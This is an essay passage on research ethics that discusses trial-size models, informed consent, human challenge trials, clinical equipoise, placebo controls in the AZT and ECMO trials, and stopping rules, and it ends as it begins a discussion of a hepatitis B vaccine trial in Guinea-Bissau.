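P(wrong choice) depends on n and on d, the true difference between the treatments in standard deviations (a measure of how much patients vary). If patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points and drug A lowers it by 3 points more than drug B, d is 0.2. The measured difference between the two groups will miss the true one by a random amount, typically √(2/n) standard deviations. The true difference is d√(n/2) times that typical error, so

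P(wrong choice) = Φ(−d√(n/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 100 patients in each group and d = 0.2, the true difference is 1.41 times the typical error, and the trial will favour the worse drug about 8% of the time.

These are the best trials for d = 0.2:

| Patients in all (N) | Best n per group | Share of patients in the trial | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected number given the worse treatment |
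| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99 | 20% | 8% | 163 |
| 100,000 | 485 | 1% | 0.09% | 576 |
| 10 million | 914 | 0.02% | 0.001% | 1,009 |

Enlarging each group by one gives one more trial patient the worse treatment, but it also makes a mistake slightly less likely for everyone who comes later. At the best n, these two effects balance. A larger N justifies a larger trial because a mistake would affect more patients. But the chance of a mistake falls roughly exponentially as n grows, so the best n grows only roughly with the logarithm of N. If there are ten thousand times as many patients, the best trial is about nine times as large.

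Researchers don't know d in advance, so Colton also worked out the best trial when d could take a range of values. He found that this trial never needs as many as a third of all the patients. Anscombe's version lets researchers stop as soon as the results are clear enough.

The formula doesn't include consent, which affects the result only by making recruitment harder. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and only 60 agree to take part. With 30 in each group, the chance of a wrong choice rises to 22%, and the expected number given the worse treatment rises from 163 to about 236. By this count, researchers should enrol another 138 people without asking, because that would spare 73 patients the worse treatment. The result is the same whether researchers tell those 138 people the truth, lie to them or tell them nothing.

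Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2017), in *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, accept that the model has a "utilitarian flavour" and say that nobody has to keep it. They report that critics have often said it gives too little weight to ethics, and that statisticians responded by modifying it. Chernoff and Petkau added "ethical costs" in 1985, and Petkau later required the trial to stop before a fixed fraction of the patients had entered it. Unlike consent, neither change gives patients a say in whether they are enrolled. If the total number of patients, N, is large enough, the benefit to them will outweigh any fixed cost, and a cap on the fraction only limits how many people researchers enrol.

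A consequentialist can answer that a strict rule of consent produces the best results in the long run. Researchers overrate their own studies, as the Tuskegee physicians did, and a rule with no exceptions stops them from acting on the mistake. This is a good reason to have the rule, but it doesn't seem to explain why the Tuskegee study was wrong. The men would still have had a complaint if the physicians had been right about the study's value and sure of keeping it secret.

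### Using people merely as means

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the best-known account of that complaint. Kant held that we must always treat people as ends in themselves, and never merely as means. The word "merely" matters because people use each other as means all the time. A patient uses a surgeon to get well, but the surgeon has agreed to it and has her own purposes in doing the work.

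Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it. The Tuskegee letter offering a diagnostic spinal tap as "special free treatment" worked the same way. On Kant's view, the number of future patients is irrelevant, because the men could not have agreed to what the physicians were doing.

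The worry also applies to small harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* discusses "net" risks, which are risks not offset by a medical benefit to the participant. Even drawing blood only for the laboratory carries a net risk and needs a justification. A competent adult's agreement can provide much of that justification.

Infants can't consent, so if research always required the subject's own consent, a blood test that could help only other infants would be wrong, and doctors would have to treat sick children by guesswork. They already do to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that about 70% of the medicines given to children have never been tested in children. A Kantian can reply that treating an infant as an end means giving proper weight to the infant's own interests, and that a parent who allows one blood test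 has done so. That is convincing when the risk is tiny, but it requires somebody to judge how much risk is too much, and the ban on using people merely as means doesn't specify a limit.

Future patients might object that a ban on useful experiments treats them as if they didn't matter. A Kantian would answer that failing to help someone is different from using her. We have a duty to help people in need, but we also have a good deal of choice about whom to help and how.

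### One complaint at a time

Contractualists start from what people could justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. To decide whether a principle can reasonably be rejected, we compare the objections of individuals rather than adding up the objections of a group.

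In Scanlon's example, a worker named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. He is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can't free him without interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

*The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) describes a hypothetical study in which ten adults each accept a 50% risk of death for a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. Suppose each death takes away 40 years of life and the better treatment gives each patient one extra healthy day. The five expected deaths take away 73,000 days. Given the small chance of success, the expected benefit equals that loss if 730 million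 people have the illness, and more people than that have migraine. If we simply add up the days, the study can be worth doing. A contractualist instead compares one volunteer's 50% chance of losing 40 years with one patient's loss of at most one day, and finds the volunteer's claim far stronger.

Refusing to add up people's claims seems much less attractive when the harms are equally serious. If a rescuer can save either one drowning person or five, most people think she should save the five. Scanlon replies that numbers can break a tie. If one person on each side has an equally strong claim, each additional person on the larger side could reasonably object if their presence made no difference. This seems right about drowning, but it means contractualists can't rule out all adding up in medicine, where subjects and future patients may both face death.

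Risk causes another difficulty. A mass vaccination campaign will probably kill somebody through a rare reaction, and once we know who that is, that person has as serious a complaint as anyone could have. Many contractualists therefore compare people's prospects beforehand, when each person faces only a tiny risk. This makes vaccination and most research acceptable. But it also means that a study imposing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death on each of 100,000 people is as easy to justify to each of them as the same study with 100 people, even though the larger study can be expected to kill ten.

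### What do patients and society owe each other?

These theories concern what researchers may do to people. A related dispute is whether people owe it to society to take part in research, so that refusing would wrong somebody.

In *The Changing Mores of Biomedical Research*, McDermott (1967), a physician introducing a colloquium of the American College of Physicians, wrote that "someone has to play God" when society's needs collide with an individual's rights. He saw a hard core of cases where society clearly needs some information, researchers can get it only by studying people who are already unlucky, and those people can't expect much in return. He didn't think most ethical problems in research were like this.

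McDermott thought society's claim was fairly new. Until the late nineteenth century, experiments on people added to knowledge without doing much to control disease, so a doctor could serve society and his patient at once. Then the yellow fever studies in Havana showed that research on a few people could benefit a great many. He compared the resulting conflict to military conscription, where society openly sacrifices some of its members' interests and spreads the decision among institutions such as draft boards. Medicine had no equivalent, because a committee of experts would lack the public backing of a jury, so the investigator "acts alone", whoever he consults. McDermott thought the Declaration of Helsinki ignored the conflict by mentioning only the individual's interests. Until society acknowledged the conflict, he concluded, it would have to trust physicians, and he admitted this was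 paternalistic.

McDermott was probably right that the conflict can be real, and that a code doesn't remove the conflict by omitting it. But conscription is a poor model for a doctor's private decision, because a draft board applies a public law and the young man knows he has been drafted. The Havana studies are also an odd precedent for overriding individuals, because Walter Reed's team gave its volunteers written contracts that described the danger. McDermott wrote that medical statesmen could settle society's research priorities "in an afternoon", which is about how long a committee took in 1969 to decide to continue the Tuskegee study. His trust in physicians looked much worse once the Tuskegee story broke, five years after he wrote this.

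The philosopher Hans Jonas denied that the benefit to future patients gives society a claim on research subjects. In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), he called progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment". He thought a society could survive conquering a disease later than it might have, though this is sad for people who have the disease now, but could not survive so well if it lost its moral values by pursuing progress too ruthlessly. He held that our descendants have a right to an unplundered planet, but "they do not have a right to new miracle cures".

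Jonas did not oppose research. He wanted researchers to first recruit the people who best understand a project and share its aims, starting with scientists, and to turn last to the sick and the dependent. He also thought averting a disaster, such as a raging epidemic, could excuse measures that would not be excusable for improving ordinary medicine.

People with fatal diseases may find it hard to accept that progress is optional. In *Scientific research is a moral duty*, Harris (2005) pointed out that AIDS was killing three million people a year and argued that it was unethical to stand by when research could help. Someone can agree that this is a strong reason to do research and to volunteer for it, and still accept Jonas's claim that a sick person's need, however great, doesn't give anyone a right to another person's body. For the same reason, few people think the state may take a kidney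 from someone who refuses to donate it.

Harris had two arguments for a duty to take part in research. One is that we ought to prevent serious harm to others when we can do so at a reasonable cost to ourselves. The other is that it is unfair to accept the benefits of research while refusing to contribute, and nearly everyone benefits from vaccines and antibiotics that exist because earlier people took part. Harris also rejected the principle in the Declaration of Helsinki that the subject's well-being takes precedence over the interests of science and society. He argued that becoming a research subject doesn't give anybody extra moral importance, and that the patients who stand to benefit may be just as vulnerable.

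He then compared taking part in research with jury service, which British citizens must perform whether they consent or not. He thought compulsory participation could be justified in principle, but only as a last resort, and he wasn't recommending it.

The fairness argument works best for small burdens, such as letting researchers keep tissue that a surgeon has already removed. It is weaker when people have contributed in other ways. Someone who pays taxes that fund research and full price for her medicines isn't obviously a free rider, and she could meet a duty to help others by nursing them. Harris would probably answer that trials need participants as well as money. That is true, but it supports asking her to take part rather than deciding for her.

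Harris did not treat everyone's interests as interchangeable. He thought conscription would almost certainly be wrong when large risks come with equally large benefits, because it would be unfair to make any particular person bear such a burden. This is close to the contractualists' reason for refusing to add up benefits. He also said that fully informed consent separates the research he defends from the Nazi experiments and Tuskegee. So even if he is right that people have a duty to take part, that duty doesn't justify keeping them uninformed.

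### A constraint or a threshold

One of the two main ways to protect a subject's claim from being outweighed is to treat it as a side constraint, a limit on action that good results do not override. If consent is a side constraint, researchers may not experiment on a competent adult without consent, whatever they could learn. The term comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which left open whether such constraints still hold when breaking one would prevent a catastrophe.

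The other possibility is that rights have a threshold, so that a right defeats ordinary benefits but gives way when enough lives are at stake. Many people find this view natural, because it seems fanatical to let a million people die rather than take a blood sample from one man who refuses.

The threshold is hard to locate. If it is 1,000 lives, an experiment that would save 999 people is a serious wrong, but one that would save 1,000 is permissible. Defenders of a threshold can reply that many real moral boundaries are vague. There is no exact speed at which driving becomes reckless, but some driving is clearly reckless.

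Research raises a more serious problem because its benefits accumulate as new patients are treated. A treatment that saves one life in every 10,000 patients will save 1,000 lives if ten million people use it. A threshold that seems very high for a single rescue can be easy for a research programme to reach over time, so it would protect subjects much less than its supporters expect.

People who think benefits to future patients can outweigh a subject's claims can answer some objections by counting only benefits that are likely and that researchers can't get in any other way. Few studies would meet that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single study rarely establishes that a treatment works, and that most studies contribute information that is useful only in combination with other studies. If a study has a one in a hundred chance of leading to a treatment that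 would save 1,000 lives, its expected benefit is 10 lives.

It is plausible that a large enough benefit to future patients could outweigh a subject's claims, but this exception would rarely matter in practice. Researchers should not decide when it applies, because they choose the estimates of benefit, and at Tuskegee those estimates were badly wrong. It would be safer for anyone planning a study to treat consent as a requirement that expected benefits cannot override.

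### Infecting volunteers on purpose

COVID-19, which was killing more than 10,000 people a day in January 2021, was about as extreme a case as medicine is likely to face. An ordinary vaccine trial has to wait for participants to catch the disease, which can take months and require tens of thousands of people. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate some volunteers, give others a placebo, and then deliberately expose all of them to the virus.

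*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed such trials early in the pandemic. The volunteers would be aged about 20 to 45, healthy, and already fairly likely to catch the virus where they lived, so the trial would add less to their risk. Researchers would first have to find a dose that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would.

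The British government commissioned a group to develop the method, and the first trial began giving SARS-CoV-2 to healthy adults aged 18 to 30 in March 2021. The researchers screened them for known risk factors and, according to *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics*, used the lowest dose that laboratory culture could measure. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that 36 people enrolled, stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days and had check-ups for about a year.

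Two of the 36 turned out to have developed antibodies before the researchers exposed them. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that 18 of the other 34 developed a sustained infection. Most of the 18 had mild symptoms, and none became seriously ill.

This is a good outcome, but 34 people are too few to show that the risk was low. If each had faced an 8% risk of serious illness, there would have been about a one in 17 chance that nobody became seriously ill. Better evidence came from people infected naturally. In *Assessing the Age Specificity of Infection Fatality Rates for COVID-19* (2020), Levin and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 10,000 infected 25-year-olds died. Screening would have lowered the risk further for the volunteers. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*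 found no reported deaths and very little lasting harm in recent challenge trials, although it warned that some complications may have gone unpublished.

The benefit was smaller than supporters had hoped in 2020. Britain began vaccinating the public that December, three months before the first volunteer received the virus, so the trial could not bring forward the first vaccine. It did let researchers study the immune response from the moment of exposure, which is almost impossible with natural infections. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) reports a second British trial, in which researchers gave the virus to adults who already had antibodies.

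For a consequentialist, the arrival of vaccines made the first trial harder to justify because it reduced the trial's expected benefit more than its risk. If the only limit is a side constraint requiring consent, vaccines made no difference, since the volunteers still agreed. This is a weakness of relying on consent alone, which would also permit a dangerous study from which nobody could learn anything.

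During the COVID-19 pandemic, tens of thousands of people told the campaign group 1Day Sooner that they were willing to be infected for research, so there was no need to infect anyone without their consent. Otherwise, the number of lives at stake might have been large enough to justify doing so. Saving many lives can't justify using unwilling people when willing ones are available, and the diseases that threaten the most lives will often attract the most volunteers.

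Volunteers can consent to risks only for themselves. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* explains that when an ethics panel considered a trial that would deliberately infect people with Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects, one of its main concerns was the risk to third parties. Researchers didn't know exactly how, or for how long, an infected person could pass the virus on. A volunteer could not accept that risk for his sexual partner or for a child she might be carrying. Quarantine helps only if researchers know how long it needs to last.

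### How much risk can consent justify?

One could argue that participants' consent is enough to justify a study that endangers only them. John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. We let people climb dangerous mountains, so perhaps we should also let them join dangerous trials. The philosopher Robert Steel takes roughly this position. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* quotes him as arguing that even a study with extremely unfavourable risks can treat participants ethically if its goals and choice of subjects are sensitive enough to their values.

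American regulations also set no clear maximum risk for consenting adults, although an ethics board must find the risk reasonable. Segal and Wendler observe that, in practice, most boards consider some risks too high for anyone.

They try to explain why the boards are right. Consent waives a right. If you invite someone into your home, you make it permissible for him to enter. But this power has limits, since agreeing to be enslaved doesn't make it permissible for others to enslave you. One explanation for the limits is that if we could permit others to impose a 50% risk of death on us, some of us would do so by mistake, and hardly anyone would gain from having the option. The other is that respecting a person includes taking her basic interests seriously, so a researcher who accepts her offer to play Russian roulette for science fails to respect her.

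This still allows people to make sacrifices for others. Segal and Wendler think that adults have a strong interest in being able to become firefighters or donate organs. They compare the risk of death from donating a kidney, about 3 to 6 in 10,000, with the risk from a kidney biopsy for research, estimated at about 1 to 30 in 10,000. They conclude that adults who can consent to donating a kidney can also consent to the biopsy.

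Steel's argument is hardest to answer when a volunteer has unusual but settled values, has thought about the danger for years and still wants to take part. Segal and Wendler reply that such people are rare, that they can usually find safer ways to help others, and that a rule has to suit everybody it covers. This is a reasonable defence of a general rule, but it doesn't show that a researcher would wrong that particular volunteer. Their argument therefore supports a cap on risk as policy better than it supports the claim that consent to very high risks is always empty.

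There is no agreement on where the cap should be. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* lists several proposals, which would lead to opposite decisions about the British COVID-19 trial. One would allow up to a 1% risk of death, roughly 17 to 33 times the risk of dying from donating a kidney. Another would allow about as much risk as organ donation, and the trial probably fell below that limit too. A third would prohibit deliberate infection with anything irreversible, incurable or possibly fatal, which would have ruled out the trial because COVID-19 could be fatal.

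Organ donation is the most useful of these comparisons, because many societies have already decided that an adult may take that much risk for someone else. But a kidney donor usually saves or greatly improves one particular person's life and will know within weeks whether the transplant worked, whereas a research volunteer adds to evidence that leads to a treatment years later, if at all. A board that borrows the limit from organ donation should therefore treat it as a maximum and approve that much risk only for a study with unusually good prospects.

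## When may a trial leave participants untreated?

Volunteers in a challenge trial accept a risk that researchers create by infecting them. In most drug trials the main danger is the patient's own disease, and researchers add to it if they hold back a treatment that would help. A researcher who is also the patient's doctor is in an awkward position, because she owes her patient good treatment but has let a computer choose it at random.

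The usual defence is that random assignment does not wrong participants if nobody knows which treatment is better. But doctors usually have some opinion before a trial starts, and the trial produces evidence as it runs.

### Clinical equipoise

The lawyer Charles Fried used the word "equipoise" in *Medical Experimentation* (1974) for the state of a doctor who has no reason to prefer either treatment. Benjamin Freedman thought this standard would make almost every trial impossible. If a doctor comparing drugs A and B thinks B is 55% likely to be better, Fried's standard requires her to give all her patients B. Even if she starts out undecided, a few good results for B will lead her to prefer it, and she will have to withdraw long before the trial could convince anyone else.

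In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), Freedman proposed a different standard, clinical equipoise, which is real disagreement among experts about which of the treatments compared in a trial is better. A doctor who leans toward treatment B may still enrol her patients if she recognises that competent colleagues prefer treatment A for reasons she can respect. Freedman reasoned that a doctor owes her patient competent care, and that the profession's knowledge, not one doctor's hunch, determines what is competent. The patient might have received A anyway at another good clinic. Freedman added that the trial must be designed so that its result can reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement.

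Clinical equipoise rules out many placebo-controlled trials. Effective migraine drugs already exist, and no expert thinks an inert pill works as well as they do. The 200-person migraine trial described earlier would therefore fail the test, unless it enrolled only people the existing drugs hadn't helped.

Freedman did not say how many experts have to disagree for clinical equipoise to exist. He clearly didn't want a majority vote, since a respected minority has often turned out to be right. But almost any treatment has a few doubters, so clinical equipoise would permit nearly any trial if one research group's doubts were enough.

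### Is a trial a kind of care?

The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected the whole approach in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003), arguing that Freedman applied the ethics of medical care to an activity with a different aim. Researchers already do things to gain knowledge that no doctor would do for a patient's good, such as extra biopsies and blinding. So Miller and Brody saw no general duty to treat every participant as well as her own doctor would. In their view, researchers have a duty not to exploit participants, which they meet by asking a worthwhile question, keeping the risks reasonable and getting informed consent.

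In a trial published in 2002, American researchers assigned 340 people with major depression to St John's wort, the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo. Sertraline was already an approved drug, so there was no clinical equipoise between it and a placebo. Neither treatment beat the placebo in this trial. About 24% of the people taking the herb responded fully, compared with 25% of those taking sertraline and 32% of those taking the placebo. Without the placebo group, the researchers would have found only that the herb did as well as an approved antidepressant, and many people would have concluded that it works.

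Defenders of equipoise reply that patients need protection because they often mistake a trial for treatment, especially when their own doctor invites them to join. Miller and Brody answer that equipoise encourages this mistake by letting doctors tell patients that they give up nothing by joining.

Miller and Brody's approach works better for a depressed adult who understands and accepts that she may get worse treatment for eight weeks. But it relies on a judgement about how much risk is reasonable, and on consent. A newborn can't consent, and a parent in a delivery ward may not take in much of what a researcher tells her. Clinical equipoise is more useful there because it limits what researchers may withhold even if a parent consents.

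### The placebo rule in the Declaration of Helsinki

The current Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven one. It allows two exceptions:

- No proven intervention exists. Researchers may then use a placebo or no treatment.
- There are compelling and scientifically sound reasons why researchers need a placebo, no treatment or a treatment other than the best proven one in order to find out whether an intervention works or is safe. In addition, the participants who go without the best proven treatment must face no extra risk of serious or irreversible harm as a result.

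The Declaration tells researchers to take extreme care not to abuse the second exception.

The second exception was once much wider. In a 2002 note, the World Medical Association required only one of its two conditions, so a good enough methodological reason could justify a placebo even in a dangerous disease. In 2008 the association required both, so scientific value can now justify discomfort but not serious harm. The St John's wort trial probably qualifies if researchers screen out people at risk of suicide and watch the rest closely. The migraine trial probably qualifies too, if participants may take a painkiller when an attack is bad. A placebo trial of an antibiotic for meningitis would not qualify, even if doctors badly needed the answer.

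The rule refers to the best *proven* intervention but doesn't specify whether people where the trial takes place must be able to get it. This gap led to the longest argument about placebos, which is over what counts as the standard of care, meaning the treatment a patient should get outside the trial. Researchers can define it by local practice or by the best proven method anywhere. In a rich country the two are usually close.

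### AZT and the attraction of placebos

In 1994 an American and French trial found that the drug AZT (zidovudine) reduced the transmission of HIV from mother to child. About 25% of babies in the placebo group became infected, against 8% in the AZT group. Women took AZT by mouth for weeks or months of pregnancy and received it intravenously during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The drug alone cost about $800 for each mother and child. Most of the world's infected pregnant women lived in countries that could not afford this, and many did not visit a clinic until late in pregnancy.

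Researchers therefore wanted to test a few weeks of AZT tablets. They could ask whether the short course was better than nothing, which meant giving some women a placebo, or whether it was about as good as the full course. The first question needs far fewer women, as the standard formula for the size of each group shows:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of babies infected in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to the conventional 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of success if the researchers' assumptions are right. In a placebo trial, d is the difference the researchers hope to detect. In a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the short course is nearly as good as the full one, d is the largest shortfall they would tolerate.

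Suppose 25% of babies become infected without treatment and the short course halves this to 12.5%. The bracket is then 0.297 and d² is 0.0156, so each group needs about 150 women. Now suppose 8% become infected under either course and the researchers want to rule out a shortfall of 2 percentage points. The bracket falls to 0.147, but d² falls much further, to 0.0004, so each group needs about 2,900 women.

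| What the trial has to show | Women per group | Women in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short course beats placebo (12.5% against 25%) | 150 | 300 |
| Short course is within 4 points of the full course (8%) | 720 | 1,440 |
| Short course is within 2 points of the full course (8%) | 2,900 | 5,800 |

In the placebo group of 150, about 38 babies would become infected, compared with 12 if the women had received the full course. The placebo design would therefore cause about 26 more infections with a disease that killed most infected children at the time.

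One could also compare each trial with having no trial. The women would then get no treatment, so the placebo group is no worse off, and the short course spares 19 babies in the other group from infection. The trial of 5,800 women is even better for its participants by this measure. If the short course is as good as the full one, about 460 of their babies would become infected, against 1,450 without any treatment. But somebody would have to buy the full course for 2,900 women, for about $2.3 million, and recruit nearly twenty times as many participants while other women waited for the result.

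The larger trial could also fail to show directly whether the short course was better than nothing, which was the question that mattered locally. If the short course's true rate was 12.5%, the trial would show that it was worse than a full course that the country couldn't afford.

### The dispute over the AZT trials

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked the placebo trials in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission* (1997). They counted 16 trials in developing countries, 15 of which gave some or all of the women no antiretroviral drug. The American government helped fund nine of those 15. Lurie and Wolfe expected hundreds of babies to be infected with HIV unnecessarily. They argued that researchers had picked the wrong question. In their view, the American data already suggested that a shorter course would work, so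 researchers should compare short courses with the proven longer one.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the article, and its executive editor, Marcia Angell, supported it in an editorial. She compared the trials to Tuskegee, where the researchers had also pointed out that their subjects would probably have gone untreated anyway. She argued that if local practice set the standard, researchers could do to poor people abroad what they may not do at home, and would have a reason to take their studies there.

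Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), replied in *Ethical Complexities of Conducting Research in Developing Countries* (1997). They said that in Malawi the AZT for one mother and child cost more than 600 times the country's annual health care spending per person. They also argued that results from American women, who did not breastfeed and were less often anaemic, might not apply there, and that a placebo group would quickly give the clear answer the host countries wanted. They quoted the head of a Ugandan research committee, who objected that these were Ugandan studies, run by Ugandans for the good of their own people.

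The first results from the disputed trials came from Bangkok, where 397 women took AZT or a placebo from the 36th week of pregnancy and did not breastfeed. The researchers announced the result in February 1998. Eighteen babies in the AZT group (9.4%) and 37 in the placebo group (18.9%) became infected with HIV. Sponsors then dropped the placebo groups from other trials. In a trial in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, where women did breastfeed, the transmission rates at three months were 15.7% with AZT and 24.9% with the placebo.

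These results support the defenders on one point. Without a placebo group, the Bangkok researchers would have had to compare the short course with an earlier figure, such as the American 25%, and would have estimated that it prevented 62% of infections. The placebo group showed that it prevented about half.

A second trial in Thailand supports the critics. Marc Lallemant and colleagues (2000), in *A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission*, enrolled 1,437 women and gave all of them AZT, in four combinations of long and short treatment for mother and baby. At the first planned review of the data, 10.5% of babies were infected when both mother and baby had short treatment, compared with 4.1% when both had long treatment, and the researchers stopped the shortest regimen. Long treatment for the mother with only three days for the baby prevented infection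 about as well as the longest regimen. So researchers could run a useful trial in a middle-income country without a placebo, although this one needed more than three times as many women as the Bangkok trial and reported more than two years later.

Lurie and Wolfe were right that some infections in the Bangkok placebo group were preventable. At the AZT group's infection rate, about 18 or 19 of the 37 infected babies would have escaped infection. Varmus and Satcher were right that nearly all 37 would have been infected without the trial. The two sides disagree about whether a researcher should be judged by comparing the placebo group with the AZT group or with what would have happened without the trial. A passer-by who knows about AZT may owe a pregnant woman in Malawi very little. A researcher who enrols her, examines her, takes her blood and has AZT in the next room probably owes her more.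 The fact that she would have got nothing anyway does little to justify his giving her a placebo.

The defence is strongest in places where nobody could have supplied the full course safely. It is weaker in Bangkok, since Lallemant's team, also working in Thailand, treated every woman in its trial. The current Declaration would prohibit the placebo groups even if they were the only way to get a quick answer, because HIV infection is serious and irreversible. Anyone who defends the placebo groups has to accept either that local practice sets the standard or that the benefit to later babies outweighed what the researchers owed to the babies in the trials.

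### When is the evidence good enough?

A placebo trial that is fair at the start can become unfair as its results show which treatment is better. Three trials of a machine for newborns show how hard it is to tell when this has happened.

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of the heart and lungs by draining a baby's blood through a tube, adding oxygen and returning it. By the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan had used it on many babies whose lungs were failing, and believed from experience that it saved most of them. Doctors elsewhere wanted a controlled trial because ECMO is invasive and can cause bleeding in the brain.

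Bartlett and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, used a method that shifts the odds toward whichever treatment is doing better. In effect, the researchers drew each baby's treatment from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. Each survival added a ball for the treatment that baby had received, and each death added one for the other treatment. The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second got conventional treatment and died, which made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO. All the later babies got ECMO and lived. This design spared babies the treatment that seemed worse, but it left only one baby who had received conventional treatment for comparison. If the two treatments were equally good, there would still have been a one in twelve chance that the only death among the twelve babies would be that baby's.

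Few doctors found this convincing. In a Boston trial reported in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and Conventional Medical Therapy in Neonates* (1989), Pearl O'Rourke and colleagues decided in advance to assign babies evenly and at random to the two treatments until four had died on one, then give every later baby the other. They stopped random assignment after 19 babies.

| Trial | Deaths with conventional treatment | Deaths with ECMO |
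| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989, random assignment | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, 1989, later babies | none assigned | 1 of 20 |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

If ECMO had made no difference in Boston, all four deaths would have fallen in the conventional group 5.4% of the time, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Older records had suggested that about 80% of such babies would die without ECMO. In the trial, 40% of the babies who did not receive it died, so the records overstated how much ECMO could help. James Ware, the trial's statistician, defended the trial by citing this kind of uncertainty. Another statistician, Richard Royall, argued in *Ethics and Statistics in Randomized Clinical Trials* (1991) that the investigators already had good reason to think ECMO better and should not have assigned anyone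 to the alternative.

The Boston team also used a consent procedure that the statistician Marvin Zelen had proposed in 1979. They assigned each baby to a treatment first, and asked for consent only if the assignment was ECMO. Parents of the ten babies in the conventional group did not learn that their child was in a trial, or that the hospital was giving other babies a treatment that might save theirs. The team reasoned that these babies were getting the usual care, and that it would be cruel to tell desperate parents about a machine and then refuse it.

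It is a humane reason, but a weak one. The parents who would have objected to the assignment were the ones who most needed to know about it, and the procedure kept them from objecting. Four of the ten babies died, and their parents never had the chance to ask for ECMO or to look for a hospital that would provide it. Even if clinical equipoise justified assigning the babies at random, it didn't justify hiding the assignment from their parents.

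British doctors remained unsure about ECMO, partly because it was expensive and they feared that survivors would be disabled. The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial (1996) asked parents for consent before assigning their babies to a treatment, and enrolled 185 babies. The organisers stopped recruitment early when interim data showed a clear advantage for ECMO. By then 59% of the babies assigned to conventional treatment had died, against 32% of those assigned to ECMO. If the conventional group had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 fewer of its babies would have died.

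Someone who thinks the Boston result was conclusive has to see those 24 deaths as what it took to convince British doctors. By Freedman's standard the British trial was justified, because the experts disagreed and the trial ended their disagreement. But clinical equipoise depends on what experts believe, so if they are slow to accept good evidence, a trial can remain permissible for longer than the evidence warrants.

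### Stopping rules

In large trials today, the decision to stop belongs to a data monitoring committee, whose independent experts see the results while the researchers and doctors do not. If two treatments are equally good and the committee tests the data five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding a false difference. So the committee can't stop the first time a difference looks significant, and statisticians set a much stricter threshold for the early looks. Under one common rule, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, the committee can stop at the first of five looks only if equally good treatments would produce a difference at least that large roughly once in 200,000 trials. By the last look, the threshold is about 4%.

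Stopping early also exaggerates the benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross the threshold for stopping when chance favours the new treatment. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Dirk Bassler and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, if the complete trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the trials that stopped early would have found a cut of about 43%. Doctors who rely on the exaggerated figure may choose a treatment whose side effects outweigh its real benefit.

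A strict threshold therefore protects future patients but disadvantages people who join late in the trial. The committee may already think one treatment is probably better while the computer still assigns some of those people to the other. The patient-horizon model bases the length of the trial on the number of people who will ever need the treatment. Under clinical equipoise, the trial continues until the data would convince reasonable experts who had disagreed. In practice, those experts keep disagreeing partly because the committee keeps the data secret. This secrecy seems acceptable if participants know beforehand that a committee will see early results and they won't, and if the committee has agreed in advance how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial.

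### Hepatitis B vaccine in Guinea-Bissau

The argument about local standards resumed in 2025 over a planned trial in Guinea-Bissau that would have left thousands of newborns without a proven hepatitis B vaccine for six weeks. The hepatitis B virus attacks the liver, and a mother can pass it to her baby during birth. According to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*, about 90% of newborns infected at birth become chronic carriers, at high risk of cirrhosis and liver cancer. A vaccine dose at birth prevents 70–95% of transmission from mothers. WHO recommends it for every baby within 24 hours, but Guinea-Bissau gives its first dose at six weeks. In 2024 the government decided to add the birth dose and planned to start by 2028.

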